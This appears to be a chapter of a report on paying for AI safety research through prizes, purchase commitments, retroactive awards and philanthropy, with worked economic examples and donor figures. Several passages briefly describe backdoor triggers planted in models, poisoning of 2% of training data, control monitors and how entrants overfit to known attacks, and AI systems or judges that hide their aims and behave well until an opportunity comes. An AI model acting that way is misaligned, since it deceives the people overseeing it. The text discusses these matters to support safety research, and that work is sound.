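A funder that offers a prize describes the result it wants and promises money to whoever produces it. If nobody does, it keeps the money. It doesn't have to choose between proposals, whereas British officials in the Alignment Project had to judge hundreds of them before any of the research was done. With a prize, somebody still has to decide what counts as success.

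### When it is better to pay for results

The choice between paying in advance and paying for results depends largely on what the funder knows. According to Gallini and Scotchmer's review *Intellectual Property* (2002), Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) was the first formal treatment of the problem. The review starts from a funder who, unlike real funders, knows what every project would cost and what its result would be worth. That funder could pick the projects with the largest net benefit and pay for them on delivery.

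A prize works best when the funder can't tell who will succeed but can recognise success. Researchers often know more about their chances than they can prove to an official, and a prize lets them use that knowledge in deciding whether to enter. A prize also avoids the difficulty Arrow saw in selling information, because the judges can examine the finding before they pay and the rules oblige them to pay if it qualifies.

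IPdigIT's *To induce innovation, should we praise the prizes* (2014) describes another weakness of advance payment, moral hazard. Once the funder has paid, it can't easily see how hard the researchers are working. Gallini and Scotchmer think the need to win the next grant mostly overcomes this, and Arrow made a similar argument about military contracts.

A prize loses much of its appeal if the funder finds it hard to recognise success. Gallini and Scotchmer warn that a sponsor can easily invent reasons to withhold the money, and researchers who expect this won't enter. A patent avoids the problem by letting customers decide what an invention is worth, but patents do little for a safety study that hardly anyone would buy.

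In 1998, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a way to combine patents and prizes. *Prizes vs Patents*, an online guide to these ideas, explains that the government would hold an auction to learn what a patent was worth to a private owner. It would then pay the inventor that price times a markup and usually let everyone use the invention for free. Kremer thought the markup should be at least two. For the $10 million study, an auction might show that the finding was worth $3 million to an AI company, but the government would still have to know that it was worth 33 times as much to everyone combined.

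### How large the prize has to be

Suppose the study has a 50% chance of success, and an outside team would gain nothing from it except the prize. If the team spends $10 million, it needs a $20 million prize to break even on average. The funder then also pays $10 million on average, the same as with a grant, so the prize's advantage has to come from attracting better teams or making them work harder.

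Now suppose two such teams enter, their chances are independent, and the funder settles ties by lot. A team succeeds half the time. When it does, half the time the other team has failed and it wins outright, and otherwise it has an even chance in the draw:

chance of winning = 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375

Each team now needs a prize of $10 million ÷ 0.375, or about $26.7 million. In return, the chance that at least one team succeeds rises from 50% to 75%. The same calculation for larger numbers of teams, with a successful study worth $100 million to the world, gives:

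| Teams | Prize each team needs | Total spent on research | Chance of at least one success | Average gain to the world after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $10 million | 50% | $40 million |
| 2 | $26.7 million | $20 million | 75% | $55 million |
| 3 | $34.3 million | $30 million | 87.5% | $57.5 million |
| 4 | $42.7 million | $40 million | 93.8% | $53.8 million |

Three teams are best here. A fourth would raise the chance of success by six percentage points, which is worth about $6 million, but would cost $10 million.

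Gallini and Scotchmer explain that offering a prize equal to the result's value works when only one team is qualified, because that team then has the same goal as society. When anyone can enter, a $100 million prize would attract nine teams in this example. They would spend a total of $90 million on something three teams would probably have achieved, so duplicated work would use up most of the benefit. Setting the prize too low is also risky. At $20 million, each of two teams would want to enter only if the other stayed out.

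Duplication is worse when both teams use the same method, because they succeed or fail together and the second adds nothing to the chance of success. Each would win only a quarter of the time and so need a $40 million prize. A grantmaker can prevent this by funding two different methods, but the sponsor of an open contest can't.

These calculations also assume that a team doesn't mind risking $10 million on a 50% chance of success. Investors who back it will want a return. If they require 20% a year and the work takes three years, their $10 million has to become $17.3 million on average, so a single team needs a prize of about $34.6 million. Paying later costs the funder nothing extra if its own investments also grow by 20% a year, which makes prizes more attractive to donors whose wealth is in AI companies.

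Many safety researchers couldn't find such investors. A university group has salaries to pay this month, and a small non-profit can't borrow against a prize it may not win. A funder can help by paying part of the money upfront. If it pays the team $5 million at the start and $10 million on success, it still spends $10 million on average, and the team risks half as much. Gallini and Scotchmer report that when the value of a result is known but the teams' efficiency isn't, the best arrangement generally combines fixed payments with prizes. But the funder then has to decide who gets the first $5 million, a choice that the prize was supposed to avoid.

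### The record outside AI

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 inducement prizes, which offer money for a future achievement. By December 2024, sponsors had awarded 12 in full and one in part, and three were still running. Nobody won the other two, which were for cheap and accurate genome sequencing and for landing a craft on the Moon. Half of the 12 fully awarded prizes took three years or less.

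Cuéllar and colleagues take this as evidence of a high success rate and propose prizes of at least $1 million each for 18 goals in AI. The list is weak evidence for that conclusion because they chose the examples themselves, and 15 of the 18 examples come from XPRIZE, which has a strong incentive to set achievable targets. An award also shows only that a team met the conditions, not that the prize caused it to do the work. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied prizes for AI alignment in 2022, mentions work by the historian Zorina Khan suggesting that many historical prizes were less successful than commonly believed.

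Successful prizes have often been for solving engineering problems, where everyone can see whether the machine works. But inventing a product may not be enough, because somebody also has to make it in quantity. An advance market commitment rewards both invention and production. The funder makes a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist, at a set price, if it meets a stated standard.

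The promise has to be binding, or buyers could force the price down after a firm has paid for the design work. Suppose a firm could spend $50 million designing a device that shows inspectors what a data centre's chips are doing. Each device would cost $1,000 to make, and governments would need 100,000. The firm would break even at $1,500 each. But once it had spent the $50 million, governments could offer $1,001, and the firm would be better off accepting than selling nothing. A firm that foresees this won't design the device. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and a contract signed before the firm starts work prevents it.

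Pneumococcal vaccine is the main test of the idea. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines for poor countries, where the disease was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how manufacturers bid for ten-year contracts to supply doses at no more than $3.50 each. The sponsors expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a firm that promised 30 million a year would get 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as an extra payment on its first sales. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010.

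The sponsors linked the money to promised capacity because, if they had only paid a subsidy on each dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

By 2016, poor countries were receiving more than 160 million doses of pneumococcal vaccine a year. Kremer and colleagues estimated that the vaccine had immunised more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. They found that coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body bought without a commitment.

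Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it. An outside review, The Unjournal's *Unjournal Evals*, recommended further robustness checks on their estimates. Still, the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the commitment.

The bigger limitation for AI safety is that the vaccine was nearly finished. One version already protected children in rich countries, and versions for poor countries were in late trials, so the commitment mostly paid for factories and distribution. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, conclude that the best design is very different for a product at an early stage. At that stage, the funder knows little about whether the technology can work and may write a specification that a useless product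 meets. For such products, Kremer and colleagues recommend that recipient countries pay part of the price, because they won't pay for a vaccine they don't want. An AI safety funder could similarly hold back part of a prize until AI companies adopt the winning method, though companies might ignore a good method because it slows them down.

Kremer and colleagues also found that offering too low a price can lose more than it saves. On one set of assumptions, $3.50 a dose was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that manufacturers would refuse. Similarly, for the $10 million study with one team, cutting the prize from $20 million to $18 million saves $1 million on average, but isn't worthwhile if it adds a 3% risk that the team stays away.

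### What contests in AI safety have produced

Contests in AI safety have been much smaller than this. The AI Alignment Prize began in November 2017, when Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *From Announcement*, offered $5,000 for work on alignment. They received over 40 entries by the end of December, and were so pleased that they paid six winners a total of $15,000. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* (Sempere, 2022) records that entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, and that the four rounds paid 17 awards worth $60,000 in total. The organisers blamed the decline on a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time.

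The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a more focused contest in early 2022 on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. A thief who puts a fake picture in front of the camera will fool anyone watching, but the system may still contain the information that the diamond is gone. The aim is to train it to report that information instead of what a person watching the camera would believe.

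Nobody had a complete solution, so the Alignment Research Center set an easier target. *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised $5,000 for any training method that survived all the counterexamples the Center had published, and up to $50,000 for a promising method that the Center hadn't considered or that took a new idea to break. A method could win even if the Center then found a new way for it to fail.

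One group of entries would have penalised the system for changing its answers abruptly when the world had changed only slightly. If thieves put up the fake picture a little faster each time, at some speed the watcher stops noticing. A system that reports what the watcher believes would then switch from "stolen" to "safe", whereas an honest system would keep answering "stolen". The Center replied that small changes in a system's stored knowledge might not correspond to small changes in the world. If the system stores facts as something like sentences, for example, adding the word "not" is a tiny change to what it stores but can represent a large change in the world.

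The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards to eight of them. By the end of the contest, the Center had received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. The entries included several new perspectives and counterexamples, but most explored methods the Center had already considered. The Center admitted that it had underestimated how much entrants' ideas would overlap, an example of the duplication problem. It also admitted making "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

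The contest was probably better at teaching people about the problem than at solving it, and the Center had listed teaching as one of the contest's main purposes. The Center published the main ideas with the reasons they failed, so later researchers could avoid repeating them.

AI Alignment Awards followed with two essay contests, funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). One was on how to stop a system from learning the wrong goal in training, and the other was on how to make sure people can shut down a powerful system. The organisers mainly wanted to find promising newcomers and accepted entries of just 500 words. Of 118 submissions, seven won between $5,000 and $16,000 and five won $1,000 each.

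Some machine learning researchers objected to the judges before the contest had finished. One said the four judges had only one first-author paper at a top conference between them, and thought outsiders would conclude that the field had plenty of money but no senior scientist willing to take its ideas seriously. Another worried about combining large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community. The organisers replied that nobody had yet defined the core problems of alignment precisely enough to set measurable criteria.

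The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 did have measurable criteria. It asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, which anyone can check by running the models. One winning task asked for a familiar saying with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending. The organisers published 11 winning tasks. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon tested them on models trained with about five times as much computing power, and found that performance still fell steadily with size on only four. Unlike the essay contests, the prize thus produced results that other researchers could test and partly overturn.

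All three of these contests offered far more than they paid:

| Contest | Largest prize on offer | Largest prize paid | Main prizes awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge | $50,000 | $20,000 | 32 |
| AI Alignment Awards | $100,000 | $16,000 | 7 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $100,000 | $5,000 | 11 |

The sponsors kept their money when nobody produced an outstanding result, which is partly how prizes should work. It also means a contest's advertised prize is a poor guide to what entrants can expect to earn.

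There is little public evidence about what happened to the winning ideas. Nobody appears to have traced whether any of them changed how an AI company trained a model. Contests may have had more effect by bringing people into the field, but some of those people would have entered it without a prize.

### Paying for work already done

Retroactive funding requires no specification. A funder pays for finished work that turned out well and hopes that researchers will expect similar payments in future. The Alignment Research Center did this on a small scale when it paid four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before its contest opened.

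*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes a larger attempt. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and helps people stay in control of it. The fund planned to pay $40,000 in prizes at the end of September 2026 and at least $60,000 in mid-December for excellent research done that year. Researchers don't have to apply, because the manager looks for good work online and welcomes suggestions. The same work can win more than once.

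This saves researchers a lot of paperwork. The fund also gives ordinary grants, and *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports over 100 applications requesting about $2.5 million, eight of which won a total of $132,000. More than nine in ten applicants therefore wrote a proposal and received no funding. But researchers who don't win a retroactive prize have done the whole project without payment, which is much more work than writing a proposal.

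The prospect of future payment is also a weak incentive. Suppose a researcher can do a $20,000 project and thinks it has a one in five chance of winning $20,000. The expected prize is only $4,000, so the researcher also needs a salary or a grant. The fund's manager intends to reward past years' work if the fund continues, but does not guarantee that it will. The announcement suggests that investors could pay researchers now for a share of any later prize. The investors would need a good deal of confidence in both the work and the fund.

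Judges can also disagree in hindsight about how valuable research was. A critic replying to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* argued that public work on corrigibility does harm, because an AI system that reliably obeys people could help a few executives seize power. A judge who agreed would pay nothing for even the most successful corrigibility research. A single manager recommends this fund's winners, subject to approval by the organisation that holds the money, so the manager's view of corrigibility matters a great deal.

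### Which safety problems suit prizes

The best candidates for prizes are problems where the winner is hard to predict and success is easy to check. The problem should also be safe to publicize, since a prize draws attention to it.

Prizes and advance purchase commitments are well suited to hardware for verifying how data centres use their chips. Under an agreement to slow AI development, governments might let companies run existing models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project has argued for converting data centres so that they can only run models. Engineers can specify in detail what a device for this purpose must do, how much it may cost and how hard it must be to tamper with. A funder could offer a prize for a working prototype, then promise to buy a set number of devices that pass testing. The purchase commitment matters because no AI company has much reason to buy a device that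 restricts it. Prizes could also work for other security technology, such as methods that let a company prove what a computation did without revealing the company's secrets.

Prizes also suit some research on the inner workings of models. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find a hidden trigger that had been planted in a model to change its behaviour. Contestants could examine the model's internal numbers. The organisers already knew the answer, so they could check entries immediately.

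A funder could turn the $10 million study into a prize in the same way. It could train 50 models to hide an aim and 50 similar models without one, keep the list secret, and pay the first team whose method sorts at least 95 of the 100 correctly. However, a method might detect planted aims but miss those that arise by themselves, for example because it picks up traces of the extra training that planted them. Varying the aims and how they are planted would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

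AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it has harmful aims, is moderately well suited to prizes. Organisers might ask for a monitoring system that uses a weak, trusted model to catch 99% of a stronger model's harmful actions within a fixed computing budget. Entries would be easy to score, but entrants will design their systems for the particular attacks in the contest. The organisers would therefore have to keep some attacks secret and pay a second team to invent new ones.

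Prizes work poorly for policy research, because recognizing a good policy idea is about as hard as coming up with one, and judges often disagree. They also work poorly in fast-changing fields if the rules name a method, because researchers may abandon a popular technique within a year, leaving the sponsor committed to paying for progress that nobody needs.

Money may not attract entrants even to suitable problems. Researchers at AI companies already earn high salaries, so a cash prize means more to academics and independent researchers. A funder might reasonably limit the prize to those two groups. Organisers also have to find likely entrants, answer their questions and give quick feedback. The first AI alignment prize faded partly because its organisers lacked the time for this work.

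### A billion-dollar prize for solving alignment

Some donors have considered a prize of $1 billion or more for solving alignment itself. Rethink Priorities tried to estimate how much research such a prize would buy, in a study that took about 16 hours and that its author called very preliminary. The author started with a rough guess that the Millennium Prizes, offered in 2000 for seven famous mathematical problems, had attracted 7 million hours of research. A well-run alignment prize might attract 175,000 hours, or roughly 90 years of full-time work. A $1 billion payout would then come to about $5,700 an hour.

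The author doubted that a $1 billion prize would attract many more entries than a $100 million prize, which would cost a tenth as much per hour of research. Both hourly costs assume that somebody wins. If nobody won, the sponsor would get the research almost free, and the researchers would bear the cost.

The main objection to prizes is that nobody can yet say what a winning entry would look like. Judges can check whether a mathematical proof works, but a company can't show that a system more capable than people is safe just by watching it behave well, because a system that hides its aims would also behave well. Delaying payment by three months, or three years, doesn't solve this if the system is waiting for a better opportunity to pursue those aims.

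A panel of experts could decide instead, perhaps under a rule that all of them must be nearly certain a solution works. A strict rule discourages entrants because the panel may reject a real solution. Suppose a team would have to spend $10 million for a 50% chance of finding a real solution. If the panel would recognise that solution only 60% of the time, the team has a 30% chance of winning, and the prize must be $33.3 million rather than $20 million for the team to break even on average. A billion-dollar prize could easily cover that difference.

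False solutions are a greater danger. Suppose the panel is wrong about only 2% of them, and 50 teams submit one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one false solution wins is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

A larger prize attracts more entries, which raises the risk that the judges will reward a flawed solution. If a distinguished panel wrongly announced that alignment was solved, every AI company would have an excuse to go faster, and that would do more harm than losing the prize money.

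Panels also disagree with one another. The announcement of the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, which gave prizes of up to $50,000 for essays, acknowledged that different judges might have picked different winners. Such disagreement matters a great deal when an award is supposed to certify that something is safe, but it hardly matters for an essay contest, where the sponsor wants useful arguments and doesn't have to accept the conclusions.

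A better option is to set partial targets. The contest on eliciting latent knowledge showed that a sponsor can reward progress on an unsolved problem if it can describe the known ways that solutions fail. Rethink Priorities lists other targets that donors have suggested, such as making image-recognition systems almost impossible to fool without lowering their normal performance. It also reports a suggestion, made to its author in a private conversation, that several $10 million contests would probably be better than one $100 million contest because they would appeal to different kinds of researcher. But meeting partial targets doesn't necessarily solve the whole problem. A method that handles every known counterexample may fail on a new one, and a team competing for the prize has no reason to look for new counterexamples.

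AI systems could take over much of the judging. They can read thousands of entries, repeat experiments and search for counterexamples far more cheaply than senior researchers can, which would have helped with the 197 proposals on latent knowledge. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but this doesn't establish whether the proof's assumptions describe a real AI system, which is usually what experts disagree about.

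An AI judge could also have the problem that the prize is meant to solve. If models can hide their aims, a judge that does so might approve a weak method for detecting hidden aims. Entrants can also use AI to write entries that please the judge. The sponsor can reduce these risks by using models from several companies as judges and testing them on entries with known flaws. I would trust such judges to reject bad entries well before I trusted them to declare that alignment is solved.

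A sponsor could pay people to break safety methods, because failures are much easier to verify than safety. One clear example is enough to show that a method fails. Baines and colleagues, for instance, changed 2% of a model's training examples and found that it mostly stopped following its charter. Another team can repeat that experiment without agreeing on what alignment means. If a sponsor offered $1 million to anyone who could make a leading safety method fail under stated conditions, and nobody claimed it for a year, that would be some evidence in the method's favour. The evidence would be much stronger if the sponsor had also paid a few strong teams in advance to try, since an unclaimed prize could otherwise mean only that the contest had attracted little effort.

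## Philanthropic funding

A donor who cares about everyone the $10 million study would protect can pay for it without earning anything back. She counts the $85 million benefit to outsiders, which AI companies ignore, and she can count benefits to people in other countries, which a national government has less reason to consider. Donors can also support work long before it has any commercial use. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to a side project in which students prepared software engineers for careers in AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the first class had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, runs several classes a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Any one AI company had little reason to pay for the programme, since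 most of its graduates would work for somebody else.

But donors can free ride on one another too. If one donor pays for the study, another who wants it done can still spend her $10 million on something else.

### How one gift displaces another

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, worked out what donors do in this position. In their model, each donor divides a budget between a public good and everything else she cares about, and doesn't mind who pays for the public good. Her choices have to satisfy:

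everything else + total spent on the public good = her budget + other people's gifts

Somebody else's gift to a public good affects a donor in the same way as a larger budget. She wants to spend only part of the increase on the public good, so she reduces her own gift.

Suppose two donors have $40 million each, and each would give $10 million to the same research programme if she were its only supporter. Each wants the programme to receive a quarter of the money available, counting her own budget and the other donor's gift. When both give, each expects $5.7 million from the other, so she counts $45.7 million as available and wants the programme to receive $11.4 million. The other donor supplies half of that, so she gives only $5.7 million.

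Now suppose the government gives the programme $4 million. The result depends on whom it taxes:

| | Each donor gives | Government gives | Programme receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor only | $10 million | Nothing | $10 million |
| Two donors | $5.7 million | Nothing | $11.4 million |
| Two donors, each taxed $2 million | $3.7 million | $4 million | $11.4 million |
| Two donors, other people taxed $4 million | $4 million | $4 million | $12 million |

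If the government funds the programme by taxing the donors, they cut their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax and the programme gains nothing. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this among the results that startled economists at the time. A small transfer of wealth from one donor to the other wouldn't change total funding either, for the same reason. If the government taxes other people instead, its $4 million raises total funding by only about $600,000.

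This example assumes that the programme can use any amount of money. The $10 million study can go ahead only if it is fully funded, which creates a different problem. Suppose two donors each value the study at $15 million, decide separately whether to offer to fund it, and split the bill if both offer. If each thinks the other has a 50% chance of offering, a donor who offers gains $10 million if they split the bill and $5 million if she pays alone. A donor who waits gains $15 million if the other offers and nothing otherwise. Both choices average $7.5 million, so each donor might as well choose at random with equal odds. There is then a 25% chance that neither offers and the study doesn't happen, even though either donor would rather have paid for all of it than go without. Donors who talk to each other can avoid this, but they still have to agree on who pays.

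### How much displacement occurs

The model leaves out the satisfaction of giving, which the economist James Andreoni called "warm glow". If a donor wants to fund a study herself, somebody else's gift is a poor substitute. Other people's gifts may even encourage her to give. Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. She told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that giving is "more fun" in partnership with other donors.

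In 2017 Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers combined the results of many earlier studies of whether government funding displaces private giving. In laboratory experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced private giving by about 64 cents on average. In studies of real donations, it was associated with an increase of about 6 cents. Real donors may not notice a government grant, or may take it as a sign that a charity is good. Governments and donors also respond to the same needs, which can hide displacement. A 2011 study of American charities by Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that government grants displaced about 75% of their value in donations, mainly because the charities then did less fundraising. Barbieri and Malueg show that, in theory, displacement can be smaller than the public contribution, equal to it or larger when donors don't know one another's incomes.

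Large professional donors are probably closer to the 1986 model than the ordinary donors in most of these studies. Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to make the last dollar in each of its programmes do about the same amount of good, which means withdrawing from work that others will fund. If the government pays for the $10 million study, and Coefficient then funds another safety project worth $80 million instead, the world gains $80 million from the government's grant rather than $100 million. But Coefficient also supports malaria prevention, and if its next-best use of the money is bed nets, a public grant intended for AI safety in effect pays for bed nets.

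Donations can also displace company spending. Alumni of MATS, a donor-funded training program for AI safety researchers, make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. Those companies might otherwise have paid for the training themselves.

### The main donors in late 2026

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. In March of that year, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had written that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, though he hoped it would.

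| Funder | Background | Giving on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funded mostly by Tuna and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | About $130 million in grants announced by summer 2026; $1 billion planned for the year across all causes |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds | Over $60 million in 2025; about $177 million in the first half of 2026 |
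| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | Up to $100 million planned for 2026 across its causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI risks also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Technical safety research made up less than half of Coefficient's 2025 figure. It received $157 million across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024.

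Coefficient appears to account for more than half of the money that donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. This reduces free riding, because a donor that large can't expect anyone else to pay for most of what it wants. But a researcher whom it turns down has few other ways to fund a large project, and Coefficient's misjudgements affect the whole field.

### Resolution's $160 million grant

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, an alignment non-profit whose founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute. Resolution announced the grant in July 2026, about a month after its launch (Pirate Wires, 2026). The grant is more than four times as large as the whole first round of the Alignment Project.

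Resolution can count on $108 million of Coefficient's $160 million grant. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions limit what Coefficient loses if Resolution can't find enough good people. But the grant is still push funding, because the conditions concern inputs rather than findings, and Coefficient bears the risk that the research leads nowhere.

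The money pays for researchers and computing power. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and offers salaries well above those at universities and other non-profits, though it can't match the shares that AI companies give their employees. It will spend the computing budget on AI systems that help with mathematics and on small and medium-sized experiments, not on large training runs. It also plans to pass on a small part of the grant to other groups.

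Resolution is looking for principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere. One aim is to prove that, given enough data and training, a method such as debate between AI systems makes unsafe behaviour very rare. Such proofs would rest on assumptions that real neural networks don't fully meet, so Resolution also plans experiments to bring practice closer to the theory. It hopes that AI systems can do much of this work, with proofs and experiments as separate checks on their mistakes. Its founders admit that this may not succeed in time, because some of those mistakes will be very hard to catch.

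They considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to advanced models, but stayed outside for two reasons. First, their research may show that alignment is harder than companies assume, and outsiders can say so more loudly. As Resolution's launch announcement put it, "We might need to yell". Second, they think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them based on experiments. Both reasons fit the theory of underfunding, since a company gains little by paying for research that might show its own plans to be unsafe. Resolution also intends to publish most of its findings, after checking whether anyone could misuse them, so companies can use them for free.

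The grant doesn't create $160 million of new research effort, since some of the founders already worked on alignment at the British institute. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers for other new groups. It doesn't currently plan to train people early in their careers.

### How funders choose grants

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make these funding decisions. Much of their work is finding founders and proposing projects to them. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving began searching for people to start new safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) describes the search as a response to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

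Coefficient also decides faster now. A typical grant needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The Alignment Project's applicants waited about five months. A donor can move this quickly partly because it doesn't have to treat all applicants alike or defend its choices to taxpayers. But when only two people decide, a shared blind spot is more likely to go unnoticed. One former grantmaker in effective altruism, the movement that provides much of this funding, has complained that no AI safety grantmaker had ever been a grantmaker at a traditional philanthropy.

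The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several part-time evaluators to recommend grants together, using what it calls the S-process. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each evaluator estimates how much good the first dollar would do at each applicant, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.
2. The evaluators discuss their estimates and revise them.
3. The funder decides how much money each evaluator's estimates will direct.
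4. A computer program hands out the money in small steps, taking the evaluators in turn. Each step goes to the applicant where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good, given what the applicant has already received.
5. The funder reviews the result and makes the final decision.

Suppose two evaluators direct $10 million each and both rank the $10 million study first. The program takes $5 million from each, and the remaining $10 million goes to their next choices. Neither can leave the study unfunded by waiting for the other to pay for it. The method also lets one evaluator fund a project that the others dislike, which a majority vote would prevent. This helps unusual research but can also help bad research.

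The process doesn't remove the temptation to free ride. An evaluator could pretend to think little of the study, leave the other evaluator to pay the full $10 million, and keep her own share for projects that only she supports. Discussion makes this harder, because she would have to argue against a study she believes in. A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, uses the same process with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. It planned to give away around $20 million in its first round, and aims to run four rounds a year with less work for applicants and evaluators.

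### Dependence on AI shares

Much of this money depends on the value of AI companies. The clearest example is the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that he and Tallinn still have a lot of money invested in AI.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could bring in much more. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. If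 3% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But charities working on poverty and animal welfare are hoping for the same money, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a fund for the public benefit. The fund may do little for safety research outside the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The document's examples of uses for the fund include large donations to traditional non-profits and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

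Share prices can also fall. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, of which $8 billion is in AI companies, and gives away 10% of her wealth each year. If AI shares lost 80% of their value, her wealth would fall to $3.6 billion and her annual giving would fall from $1 billion to $360 million. Chen asked people who know the field how likely a fall of that size was within two years. One reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) recalls an earlier loss, the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of effective altruism's main backers until 2022.

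A commenter in Chen's post replies that donations would matter less after a crash, because if AI companies lose most of their value when progress stalls, the dangers of advanced AI are further away and researchers have more time. That's reasonable if stalled progress causes the crash. But shares might also fall because interest rates rise or competition drives down prices, while the models keep improving. Companies would then be likely to cut their safety budgets just as donors were cutting theirs. Donors can protect researchers by selling some shares early and promising money for several years ahead. Coefficient's grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety research group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

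### Grants from AI companies to outside researchers

AI companies also pay outsiders directly, though in much smaller amounts. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about 0.015% of what it expected to spend on computing in 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies the funding by arguing that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some ideas are best pursued outside the companies.

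The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum manages, gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations in December 2025. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund intends to spend its remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles, as the forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains.

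Some companies give computing power instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for retraining models, to people studying the safety of models that anyone can download. The suggested topics include the risks of the company's own type of product. Computing power is often what outside researchers lack most, but credits are useful only for research that suits the service, and they give researchers a reason to keep using it.

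### Whether researchers can stay independent

Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still funds it. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

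Philanthropic funding could bias research even if nobody gives improper instructions. A finding that took 1% off Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of its co-founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion. Researchers who hope for some of that money might unconsciously avoid questions whose answers could hurt the company. Many also hope to work at an AI company, or need a company's permission to study an unreleased model.

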